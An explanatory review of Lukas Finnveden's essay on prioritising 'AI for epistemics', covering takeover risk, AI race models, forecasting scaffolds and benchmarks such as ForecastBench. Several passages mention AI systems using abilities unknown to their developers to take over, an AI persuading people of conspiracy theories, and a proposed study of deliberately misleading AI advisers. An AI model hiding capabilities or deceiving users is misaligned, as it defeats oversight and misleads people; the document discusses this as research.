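# Lukas Finnveden on what to prioritise in "AI for epistemics"

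## What the essay argues and why it says to start early

"AI for epistemics" is work on making AI help people and institutions reach true, well-supported beliefs. "Epistemics" here covers all the ways a society finds things out and comes to agree on them, from laboratory research to ministerial briefings. The researcher Lukas Finnveden wrote *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, an essay on which projects would do most to make AI a good influence on those processes, and why people should start now. Forethought, a research organisation that works on how society can prepare for very capable AI, published it in August 2024. According to Forethought, Finnveden had earlier worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Finnveden has since moved to Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

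The essay has three main forerunners. Finnveden and seven other researchers wrote *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021), which proposed holding AI systems to a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Finnveden's own list of possible projects, *Project ideas: Epistemics* (January 2024), included an earlier version of the argument for urgency. Finnveden credits many of the ideas in both the list and the essay to Carl Shulman, a researcher who set them out at length in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

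Finnveden sorts the work into two categories. The first is improving AI's ability to find out, predict and explain what is true (its epistemic capabilities) faster than its other abilities. The second is helping information that AI discovers to spread, and helping people trust it as much as it deserves and no more. Most of the essay covers the first category and tests for telling which projects will last. Finnveden attributes this emphasis to how the essay came to be written, and says twice that the second category is no less important.

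### Why AI's influence on belief matters

The background to the essay is transformative AI, meaning AI that can automate almost all economically relevant work. Such AI would do most of the work of producing and communicating knowledge, including persuasion. Finnveden expects thorough investigations to become cheap to commission, because developers can copy software for free. Developers can also control exactly what information a model is given, which allows repeatable experiments on which ways of reasoning lead to right answers. However, people who hand their decisions to AI are under less pressure to keep their own beliefs in order.

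Finnveden argues that the stakes are high because of the risk of "unforced errors". Almost no powerful person wants AI to seize control from humanity or wants humanity to die out, so Finnveden thinks that if either happens, the most likely reason is that people misjudged the danger. Finnveden's own probability of an AI takeover "would more than halve" if people were going to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about takeover risk (so that events they rate at 20% happen about a fifth of the time).

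That figure is Finnveden's personal judgement, with no calculation behind it. He also gives no starting probability, so the figure can't be converted into an absolute reduction in risk. For a funder, it is best read as a rough guess at how much complete success on one question would reduce the risk. A project that improves the beliefs of a few officials would achieve some unknown fraction of that reduction.

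In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman uses COVID-19 as an example of errors that better advice might have prevented. Shulman describes local officials in Wuhan who may have had reason to keep bad news from their superiors, a US health agency that blocked other laboratories' tests while its own test failed, and governments that haggled over vaccine prices and lost ten or a hundred dollars for each one they saved. Several of these people lacked good incentives as much as information. Shulman argues that advice from an AI that everyone knows to be honest would change the incentives too, because officials could defend a decision by pointing to the advice and would look worse if they ignored it and things went wrong. That seems plausible, but the public would have to trust the AI, and its advice would have to be accurate.

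### From true belief to safe action

Finnveden notes in a footnote that even a leader with perfect information may take a large risk if a rival is about to take it anyway. This could happen in a race whose participants think the difference between winning and losing to a rival is about as large as the difference between losing and an AI takeover. Finnveden thinks a government that saw a serious risk would probably stop a race between its own companies, so the hard case is a race between states. Finnveden is "decently optimistic" that states would also stop if everyone involved put the chance of takeover at 20% or more.

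Some invented numbers show what that optimism depends on. Suppose a state values losing the race at 0 and winning it at 1. If both states race, there is a 20% chance of takeover, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. If only one races, the chance of takeover is 10%, and otherwise the racing state wins. If both stop, there is no takeover and each gets 0.5. The table gives the expected value to one state when takeover is worth −1 and when it is worth −10.

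| What the two states do | Takeover worth −1 | Takeover worth −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.2 | −1.6 |
| This state races alone | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| This state stops, the rival races | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Both stop | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If takeover is valued at −1, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint halt. At −10, each does better by stopping whatever the other does. In both columns, the states hold the same correct beliefs about the probabilities. So we can't predict much from a shared estimate of 20% without knowing how leaders compare defeat with takeover.

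Formal work on AI races supports this. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states choosing between a full pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. It includes a separate variable for how much the winner gains over the loser, so that subordination to a rival can count as less bad than uncontrolled AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) supports Finnveden's view. It argues that rational, well-informed states face a "trust dilemma", in which each would be better off if all held back, and that they can all do so once they share an understanding of the danger.

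Economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more guarded in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the firms start level with safety, keeping pace with it for ever is at least as good for them as racing for ever when the effective hazard of racing reaches (1 − *g*)(α − β). But in a middle range of hazards, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so firms that understand the danger perfectly can still race, each because the other does. Racing stops being an equilibrium only at high hazards. The model is of companies, though Fudenberg and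 Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Yet in an older model, from *Racing to the precipice*, which Shulman wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom, teams that know more about one another's progress run greater risks. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that result holds only in races where a small lead nearly decides the outcome. In less decisive races, public knowledge of capabilities helps, because rivals who find that they are far apart compete less. Better epistemics about the danger and better epistemics about a competitor can therefore have opposite effects on risk, a distinction Finnveden's estimate leaves out.

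In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI progress after becoming convinced over a few months that investing in safety was no longer enough. This is a real case to set beside the models, and here a change of belief clearly changed what someone advocates. Amodei also says in the essay that declining to build AI could simply leave it to authoritarian powers, which is the reasoning in Finnveden's footnote. Extinction through deliberate brinkmanship raises a similar difficulty. Finnveden suspects that countries would find a better way if there were common knowledge of the danger, but common knowledge requires more than accurate belief, because each side must also know that the other knows.

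### Whether early choices last

Finnveden's reason for starting early is path dependence, meaning that early choices have lasting effects that later effort does not easily undo. Importance alone would not be enough, since important work can often wait and, by his own argument, later AI will be better at it. He offers five arguments for path dependence and calls them less solid than the case for importance.

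**Comparison with the present.** Finnveden observes that society today knows less than its technology allows, because political and self-serving incentives distort what people believe, and he sees no reason for those incentives to vanish. The observation is hard to dispute, but it shows only that good tools do not guarantee good epistemics, not that the starting point decides the outcome. A closer analogy comes from *Truthful AI*, where Evans and colleagues point out that corruption varies a great deal between countries, although customers everywhere would rather deal with honest firms. Market pressure evidently leaves room for different norms to take hold.

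Finnveden argues that people often accept the truth when someone presents it clearly, but that people with poor methods cannot easily tell which new methods are better. This would create feedback loops in which both good and poor epistemics sustain themselves. There is decent evidence for the first claim. Research reviewed in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) finds that people across parties generally move in the right direction after a correction, and that even those who distrust fact-checkers move somewhat.

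There is also evidence that people struggle to tell a good source from a bad one. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants talked to an AI that argued for a conspiracy theory and others to an AI that argued against one. Trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale in the first group and by 0.37 in the second. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as better and judged the two AIs about equally unbiased. The difference in trust was small, and the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. Participants had also picked theories they already half believed, so one AI agreed with them and the other contradicted them. Still, ordinary users often want to hear that they are right, and the more misleading AI gained more trust.

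Rose Hadshar of Forethought and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who co-led *Truthful AI*, develop the feedback argument in an April 2026 article for Forethought on the good, bad and ugly ways AI could affect epistemics. They add two loops specific to AI. Models produce text that later models train on, so errors can carry over, and the behaviour of early systems shapes what users expect and will pay for. Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt also describe two counter-forces. First, distorting a society's beliefs has always taken many willing helpers, and worse distortions provoke more opposition. Second, people adapt by losing faith in bad sources and finding new ways to check claims. They expect AI to weaken both counter-forces, the first by replacing the helpers with cheap automated labour and the second by changing the environment faster than people can adjust.

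Their historical evidence is weaker. They cite the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as examples of good epistemics reinforcing itself, and cults that cut members off from skeptical relatives as examples of bad epistemics doing the same. These examples show that such loops exist, but the Scientific Revolution also began in a society with poor methods by later standards, which is some evidence that a bad start can be escaped. The claim about speed is a forecast, and they concede in a footnote that runaway dynamics may be more likely for very bad epistemics than for very good.

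**Veil of ignorance.** People may agree to trust a new method while they still expect it to support their views, then turn against it once they learn that it doesn't. So the time to win agreement on AI-based methods would be before anyone knows what answers they will give on contested questions. Finnveden made this argument in 2024 by reasoning about motives. Later studies support the mechanism, but also suggest that people already have some idea which side AI models favour. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study with 7,434 participants, found that liberals on average approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model tested except Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company. Preliminary work by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, cited in the fact-checking paper, suggests that Republicans on X tend to ask Grok rather than the more neutral Perplexity. And as the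 title of *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) indicates, a chatbot is less able to persuade people who think it is partisan.

Approval doesn't measure accuracy, and the leans varied from issue to issue. People also still don't know what a trusted AI would say about questions nobody has yet asked one, such as the likely effects of a treaty still under negotiation. But anyone planning a project around this argument has less time than it seemed in 2024, and can expect people to split along political lines from the outset.

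**Early investment.** Finnveden can imagine AI companies continuing to make their models strong forecasters and strategists, but can equally imagine them focusing almost entirely on technical research. Finnveden acknowledges that this is the weakest of the five, since being able to imagine both futures may only reflect ignorance. A footnote adds that neglect would probably cause a delay rather than a permanent loss, because sufficiently capable AI would be easy to apply to epistemic work later. Even a year's delay could be very harmful, though, if it fell when governments had to decide what to do about transformative AI. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, a 2026 revision of the argument, Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt write that several useful tools could already work well on existing models but nobody has built them, which suggests that investment doesn't happen automatically.

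**Distribution.** Who gets powerful epistemic tools, and in what order, may determine whether people use them to make important decisions. Finnveden would like AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get them at about the same time, so that each can check the others. Again, this reasoning is plausible but lacks direct evidence. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman illustrates the problem with a government that asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and is told that a rule favourable to OpenAI would be best. The government has good reason to doubt the answer, but if it lags far behind in AI, it can do little to check it.

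The January list also contained an argument about reputation, which may be more useful to someone choosing a project than any of the five. Finnveden noted that trust takes years to earn, so an institution that ought to be trusted at a critical moment has to start building its track record well before then. Even very cheap AI labour could not produce that record quickly.

### The three goals

Finnveden draws three goals from these arguments, each meant to be important and open to early influence. The first is that society adopts good norms and practices for AI as a producer of knowledge, so that AI's discoveries can spread widely and earn appropriate trust. The second is that it does the same for AI as a communicator, so that spreading true information is easy for AI and persuading people of falsehoods is relatively hard. The third is that, for any given level of general ability, AI has high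 epistemic capabilities and people justifiably trust them.

The comparison with general ability in that last goal matters because a model that improves equally at everything brings new dangers along with new insight. Finnveden makes the comparison in three ways. The most intuitive is to compare how well AI persuades people of true things with how well it persuades them of anything at all. In a Google DeepMind evaluation that Finnveden cites, models were significantly better at persuading people of truths. But the conspiracy experiment shows that models can also argue effectively for falsehoods, which is a reason not to rely on that result.

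Finnveden also suspects, without being confident, that it is good for understanding of the world (forecasting, policy, strategy, philosophy) to stay ahead of new technology, which can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands. The two seem separable enough to advance at different speeds. People building technology usually get quick feedback on whether something works and can often reduce their problem to precise mathematics, so they can generate many ideas and keep whichever succeed. Policy analysts rarely have either advantage, so they need reasoning they can trust before they see the results.

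The remaining comparison is between the knowledge that developers can use for their own goals and the knowledge that AI systems could use for theirs. If the systems have more, a takeover becomes more likely, because they could use abilities their developers did not know about. Finnveden sees a problem even if no AI attempts a takeover, because developers could use a model's full ability for aims that are easy to measure, such as building a powerful technology, but only part of it for aims that are hard to measure, such as judging whether releasing that technology would cause a catastrophe.

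## How to decide whether a project is worth doing

A funder can ask whether a project speeds up understanding or building, if the two can advance at different speeds. Finnveden also suggests asking how long the benefit would last, whether someone else would provide it anyway, and whom the project might persuade. He offers these as rules of thumb, and a project can fail one and still be worth doing.

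### Does it favour understanding over building?

In the 2024 Forethought essay, Finnveden lists four differences between building technology and understanding the world. People building technology get better feedback and can use more precise mathematics. Their work is also more modular, so a specialist can work on one piece, whereas understanding the world tends to mean combining messy evidence from many fields. Finally, technology is less political, so people who forecast or analyse policy have to correct more for bias. Finnveden accepts that all four differences have exceptions.

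Finnveden thinks feedback and mathematical models matter most because they determine which methods can work. With plenty of feedback, developers can train a neural network without knowing how it reaches its answers. With a precise model, a theorist can check new ideas quickly. Someone advising on a treaty has neither, and must rely on loose reasoning and on intuitions from a few cases or other fields. A project that makes this kind of reasoning more reliable should therefore help understanding more than it helps building.

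Forecasting fits the distinction less well than Finnveden's other examples of understanding (policy, strategy and philosophy). A question about next month's election soon has an answer, so developers can improve a short-range forecaster much as they improve a coding agent. Short-range forecasting is therefore the easiest kind of understanding to work on, but also the kind AI companies and their investors are least likely to neglect.

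### Will more computation make it obsolete?

Finnveden expects many short-run improvements to stop mattering after a couple of years. One reason is the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods that use more computation tend to overtake methods built on human knowledge. Finnveden therefore favours projects that benefit from larger computing budgets, such as ways of turning computation into training data. Researchers can test prototypes of these now, even if the full versions are still too expensive.

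Forecasting scaffolds are a good test of this advice because people have measured how much they help. A scaffold is the software around an existing model, such as prompts, search tools and rules for combining several answers. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments for AI forecasters ("bots") and enters simple bots of its own, which use one search and one prompt. In early 2025 a simple bot running OpenAI's o1 model came first, and one running o3 came second in the next tournament. Metaculus concluded at the time that models mattered more than prompts.

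By autumn 2025 most serious competitors were using the best models, and the differences between scaffolds began to show. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* of 39 developers found that scaffolding matters much more once everyone has a frontier model. The five best scaffolded bots beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points per question on a scale that measures accuracy relative to other forecasters. Base models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) equates this lead with roughly 6 to 12 months of progress, which it summarises as about nine.

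Scott Alexander repeated the nine-month figure in mid-2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, noting that it was about nine months old and that several people in the field thought it too low. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models were "only about six months behind" the specialised ones, but gave no calculation. The specialised models' lead may have shrunk, or the two figures may be rough estimates of the same lead.

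Nine months probably overstates what a typical scaffold is worth, since some of the top five bots' margin in any tournament comes from luck. The figure also depends on how fast base models improve. If they gained 1.8 points a month instead of 0.9, an eight-point lead would equal four to five months of improvement. The lead persisted in spring 2026. Metaculus reports that the tournament that season was the first in which none of its simple bots reached the top ten, and only one made the top twenty.

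The size of a project's lead over plainly prompted models matters less than whether the team can renew it. Suppose a team spends six months building a scaffold that improves the best model at the start by as much as nine months of AI progress would. If the team keeps that model, the finished tool will be only three months ahead of the newest model with a plain prompt. If the team can swap in the newest model and the scaffold helps as much as before, the lead is nine months again. But the scaffold may help newer models less. *Helpful vs. Harmful Complexity for Forecasting*, by a competitor in the tournaments, suggests that many of the easier scaffolding gains end up built into the models themselves.

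Scaffolds can at least be quick to build. In the autumn 2025 survey, development time was almost uncorrelated with score, and the ten best bots took anywhere from under 40 hours to more than four months of full-time work. A lead that lasts half a year can easily justify a week's work, particularly if an important decision falls in that time.

### Will industry do it better anyway?

A method that will stay useful as computing budgets grow can still be a poor choice if a company with more money will develop it anyway. Finnveden's examples are training models on synthetic data, making agents that can work for longer, and teaching AI to use software designed for people. All of these would greatly improve epistemic tools, but companies already have huge incentives to work on them. He advises epistemic projects to leave such work to those companies but stay in close contact with them, so that the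 projects can plan around the companies' advances and perhaps use unreleased prototypes.

Forecasting has moved towards this category since 2024. Start-ups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen now sell specialised AI forecasters. One founder told Alexander that their AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and another said theirs was beating the stock market by 25%. With returns like these available, accurate short-range forecasting doesn't need philanthropic funding.

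However, the most profitable questions are those people can bet or trade on. It is much harder to profit from a good analysis of how a treaty would work over 20 years. Even forecasts of what would happen if a government adopted a policy attract few bettors, because a market has to refund everyone if the government doesn't adopt it. The start-ups offer such conditional forecasts, but Alexander reports that a test by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier found AI significantly worse at them than at ordinary questions. A funder who wants to avoid duplicating industry's work should look at these less profitable questions first.

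### If the direct effect fades, will it still convince anyone?

Everything so far concerns direct strategies, which themselves improve AI's role in epistemics. Finnveden contrasts them with indirect strategies, which produce demonstrations, tests or arguments showing that AI with strong epistemic capabilities is coming, so that others invest and prepare. For example, a government that sees an AI company's forecasting system outperform its own analysts might demand more transparency from the company or acquire the expertise to check such tools itself.

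Indirect work is much easier. It is simple to measure whether a demonstration works, and the methods behind it don't have to carry over to later models. It also doesn't matter if a better-funded rival eventually displaces the organisation that made the demonstration, as long as the right people have seen it. Starting early also gives the tools and their makers more time to build a track record.

Finnveden is still only "somewhat" in favour of indirect strategies. He is unsure whether a demonstration in one field would change many minds, since people may judge AI mainly by how clever it seems in conversation, how it scores on other tests or how fast it is changing the world. He would limit indirect work to what has the most leverage, which means always having good forecasting benchmarks and getting forecasting services to important people as soon as the services work well, or even earlier.

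One reason for pessimism is that forecasting with explicit probabilities never caught on widely among people, even though it often helps. Finnveden guesses that it didn't help enough for good forecasters without professional experience to outcompete established professionals, and that the professionals were slow to change their habits. He expects adoption to be easier with AI. Developers already measure its performance in numbers, so scoring its probabilities requires little cultural change. AI will also eventually have many other advantages over human experts, which will give organisations strong reasons to switch.

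Later experience supports part of this. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes getting a forecast in five minutes for $8, where a team of leading human forecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. Alexander also thinks an AI product with a well-known name is easier to explain to a sceptical colleague than a group of unknown experts. But people who buy a forecast may not act on it. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree to slow AI through a treaty enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. Alexander's movement was putting a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, and Alexander decided that the forecasters were probably not good at this kind of question.

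That may have been the right decision, since Alexander also reports that forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. But this poor record is a problem for indirect strategies, because Alexander considers politicians hard to convince and people in AI safety easy to convince, and people in AI safety mainly want forecasts about AI. A demonstration would do more good if it helped its audience make a decision and answered the kind of question on which the method has already done well.

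### Where should the work happen?

Finnveden sees two advantages in working inside AI companies. Developers can fit their tools to the needs of colleagues whose decisions matter a lot, and they will still have access to the best models if outside projects fall too far behind to compete. He thinks the next best option is to work outside but consult people at the companies, who may start similar projects or give outsiders privileged access to their models if the tools impress them.

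Mantic worked with the AI company Thinking Machines to train an open-weight model on forecasting questions, and Metaculus reports that the trained model matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro. This is close to Finnveden's second option, although the aim was to build a better forecaster, not to inform Thinking Machines' own decisions. Google DeepMind has used human superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) to predict risks from one of its models, so at least one leading company has wanted this kind of advice.

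Finnveden suggests improving the tools elsewhere before working with governments, where he expects more friction. He holds this view weakly and would be glad to see someone who knows government well try sooner. He also worried that the technology of 2024 wasn't yet good enough to be really helpful, but that is a much weaker reason to wait now that AI forecasters are close to the best humans on ordinary questions. There is still little evidence that governments use them. In mid-2026 Alexander could only hope that parts of government would seek their advice, and imagined defence analysts quoting an AI forecast in a presentation to promote their preferred fighter jet.

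A team inside an AI company has access to the best models, but outsiders have good reason to doubt its tools on any question that affects the company. In their 2026 article for Forethought, Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that few organisations have both ample resources and incentives that match the public good. As a compromise, they suggest that smaller organisations with better incentives publish evaluations of the tools that larger ones build, which takes fewer resources than building rival tools.

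### Three projects compared

The table lists answers to these questions for three possible projects: a hand-built forecasting scaffold, a system that writes forecasting questions and later looks up the answers, and an automated review that finds randomised trials of medical treatments and combines their results. Finnveden recommends the second and gives the third as an example of work that is too narrow. The other entries are inferences from the evidence so far.

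| | Forecasting scaffold | Question-writing system | Review of medical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours understanding? | Yes, mainly of the near future | Yes, and it helps researchers compare ways of reasoning | Yes, but only within one structured task |
| Survives more computation? | For 6 to 12 months, unless the team keeps updating it | Yes, since more computation produces more questions | Doubtful, as general agents may learn to do it |
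| Will industry do it? | Start-ups already do | In part, to train their own forecasters | Probably, given the demand from medicine |
| Could it convince people? | Yes, if it helps with a decision they face | Yes, by supplying benchmarks | Perhaps about medicine, less so about strategy |
| Best place to work | Close to the user | Outside companies, with public results | With medical researchers |

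The question-writing system does best, mainly because it uses computation, while the scaffold relies on human knowledge. In 2024 Finnveden worried that models might not yet be good enough to make automatic question-writing easy. Metaculus now runs a small tournament on automatically generated questions, and 54% of the developers it surveyed found this useful for improving their bots. The remaining opportunity is therefore to generate harder questions, such as those about policy, and to make the results public.

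Finnveden objects to the medical review because a team could automate it perfectly without speeding up strategic work very much. He wants "ambitious epistemic assistance", meaning AI that does a large amount of epistemic work, such as flexible policy analysis or working out how a threat might unfold, in a way that could scale up to be extremely valuable. His objection is about scale, and a medical review could still save lives. It could also earn a reputation for accuracy in a field where people can check the answers, and the essay's argument about track records gives some reason to value that.

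The scaffold is the hardest of the three to judge in general. It is a poor way to make lasting improvements to AI, but a team that can build one in a few weeks for an official who must make a decision this year may do more good than it would with either of the other two projects.

### What changes when AI does the development

Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt revised this advice in April 2026 to account for AI doing more of the research and engineering. They say the main obstacle two years earlier was model quality, but by 2026 it was increasingly a lack of development effort. As AI takes over that effort, they expect three other bottlenecks to become more important.

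The first bottleneck is computing power. Anyone with a large enough budget will be able to turn it into strong epistemic tools quickly, which favours rich organisations. The second is adoption and trust, because a good tool achieves little if the right people don't use it. The last is ground truth, an independent record of right answers that developers can use to score a tool. Coding agents are good partly because it is easy to check whether code works. It is much harder to tell whether an explanation of a philosophical concept has clarified it or merely feels satisfying. Human judges can assess this instead, but they become relatively expensive as AI makes the rest of development cheaper.

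The authors therefore advise persuading AI companies, large philanthropic funders and governments that epistemic tools are worth a share of their computing budgets, and helping them develop good judgment about which tools to build. This gives indirect work a bigger role than it had in the 2024 essay. The authors think there is probably already demand for forecasting, so the persuasion should focus on tools in less demand.

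They also recommend preparing data that future tools will need, and describe three ways to do it:

- Collect it now, for example by gathering many human judgements about what wise decisions look like.
- Set up a process that accumulates it, such as recording researchers' internal discussions in order to automate their kind of research later.
- Design a way for AI to generate it, such as a self-play loop (in which a model improves by working with or against copies of itself) that should become more truthful with more computation.

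The first two are urgent because they happen at human speed. Suppose a tool needs 18 months of recorded discussions and two years of engineering. If AI cuts the engineering to two months, the recordings will determine when the tool is ready, and nobody can record meetings that have already taken place. The case for the third is that a model might be able to improve a great deal through the right loop before it is capable enough to invent that loop itself.

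This is a stricter test of durability. In 2024 the danger was that bigger models would make a method unnecessary. Now a funder also has to ask whether AI could rebuild the whole project in a few weeks once computing power is available. Most scaffolds would fail this test, and so would much ordinary software. But the authors make an exception where adoption is the main obstacle, because even a mediocre early tool can make people familiar with the idea and show developers what users need. They acknowledge that this exception may conflict with their concern that people will keep relying on a bad tool because it came first.

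### Could it speed up AI in general?

One commenter on the 2026 article objected that general improvements to AI's epistemics would also improve its other capabilities. Much of research is working out what the problem is, what people already know about it and what follows from that. An AI that does this better will be a better researcher, including in AI. The commenter doubted that every gain in epistemics must bring an equal gain in capabilities, and had argued in an earlier post, *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, that the trade might be worth making. Models that are better at catching their own errors would flatter users less and could help researchers think through the conceptual problems of making AI safe.

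Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, raised a related problem with Ben Goldhaber. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber predicts that AI advisers with reliable, shared methods would recognise existential risks and help humanity coordinate a response. Dai later pointed out that AI needs far more data than people do to learn the same thing. It makes up for this where data or feedback is plentiful, as in mathematics and coding, but lags in philosophy and long-term strategy. If good epistemics requires AI to learn from as little data as people do, achieving it could make AI more capable at almost everything. Goldhaber suggested instead investing heavily in data and feedback on good reasoning in these areas, or building extensive scaffolding around existing models.

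The objection exposes a conflict within Finnveden's tests. Methods that turn computation into ability stay useful longest, but they are also the most likely to be useful for building technology. Finnveden recognises this in one case, where he declines to recommend research on training models mostly on synthetic data because it could advance AI capabilities enough to do more harm than good, even though some long-range forecasting experiments would need it. A funder could check every project for this risk by asking whether its method would help just as much with designing chips or writing code. A technique for learning from fewer examples probably would, while a study of which arguments mislead people about a treaty probably wouldn't. Slow-to-gather data on human judgement looks especially good by this standard, because it is specific to epistemics and hard for later AI to replace.

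The essay also doesn't rank AI for epistemics against other work on AI safety. A commenter on the EA Forum asked why it would be more important than testing models for deception or for skill at cyberattacks. Finnveden estimates how much good beliefs would reduce the risk of takeover, but this doesn't answer the question because it doesn't show what one more grant would achieve. Some projects would help with both kinds of work. For example, Finnveden proposes studies in which one team makes an AI adviser as subtly misleading as possible and researchers see whether people notice, which would also reveal something about the dangers of deceptive AI. But a funder choosing between a forecasting benchmark and a cybersecurity test would need to estimate how much each is likely to change what a company or government does, and Finnveden's questions are designed only to compare epistemic projects with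 one another.

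## Building and testing AI forecasters

Forecasting questions eventually have answers, so anyone can score the forecaster. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities someone gave and the outcomes, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. A 70% forecast for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

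A single outcome is weak evidence, though. If an event has a true chance of 70%, someone who answers 60% will on average score only 0.01 worse than someone who answers 70%, and it takes a great many questions to tell a difference that small from luck. Much of Finnveden's advice on forecasting is therefore about where to get questions.

### A method for each time range

In the 2024 Forethought essay, Finnveden imagines that future AI forecasters will learn differently depending on how far ahead they look. For events in the next few days, one AI would write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, a second would forecast the answers, and a third would read the newspaper and record the correct ones. This would produce so much data that models could learn rules of thumb nobody could put into words.

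Outcomes 1 to 12 months away arrive too slowly for that. Researchers could instead tell copies of a model to reason in different ways, check that they did, and see which did best. They could then train models on examples of the better reasoning. Finnveden describes the 1-to-12-month range as a "lab" for finding out which arguments and methods work.

Forecasts more than a year ahead have no outcomes to train on, so people would have to judge them by their reasoning, using lessons from the medium range. People need to be able to understand those lessons. "Arguments from analogy tend to work poorly" could help someone assess a 20-year forecast, but a 100,000-word prompt that gets good results for unknown reasons couldn't. The plan's weakest point is its assumption that whatever works over six months still works over ten years.

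### Benchmarks and the claim of parity

Finnveden recommends benchmarks because they motivate developers and show when models are getting very good. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with human superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. The research group Epoch AI points out that models therefore can't have seen the answers in training. Half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The other half are "market" questions, which come from prediction sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. For these, forecasters see the site's probability as it stood ten days before their answers are due.

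The superforecasters and the latest models have answered different questions, so FRI adjusts their Brier scores for question difficulty. In early 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds estimated in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017 points, or about a year of progress. They projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

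AI systems appeared to match superforecasters by July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports no statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no system had done before. FRI tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters and got p-values between 0.14 and 0.41, which doesn't prove that they are equally accurate. FRI calls the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

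The human forecasts in this comparison come from a single round by 39 superforecasters in July 2024. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasting, objects that this baseline is old. It adds that the forecasters hardly updated their answers and worked largely alone, although research shows that teams do better. People's skill has probably changed little in two years, so the working conditions seem the more serious problem. But the Forecasting Research Institute uses the median of the group's forecasts, and a commenter on its *How well can large language models predict the future* noted that a crowd's median is typically more accurate than any one member. This makes the human baseline harder to beat, at least for a single model, though Cassi combines several.

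Another weakness of market questions is that a forecaster can do well by copying the price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated the scores of 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than copying the price would have. After correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. Without the price, FRI's own baseline models had a median score of 51.5 on a 100-point scale, where always answering 50% would score 50. With the price, their median was 68.1, but copying it would have scored 70.9.

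Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market price, scoring 5.7 and 4.7 points above the score for copying it. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so the finding that the two performed about equally still holds. But on these questions, it means that both add a similar, fairly small amount to an estimate that other people have already made. Half of the market questions also had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for judgement. Dominus recommends publishing the score for copying alongside the rankings, which would be an easy improvement.

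Metaculus's tournaments avoid the old baseline by recruiting professional forecasters each time, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). Two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The table gives the bot team's average score against the professionals in each round, where a negative number means the professionals won.

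| Round | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots showed no clear improvement until 2026, when most of the gap disappeared. But these tournaments are small. In spring the teams had only 99 questions in common, and Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval for the gap of −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals could have had a real lead of several points. Individual professionals also did better than the team scores suggest. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

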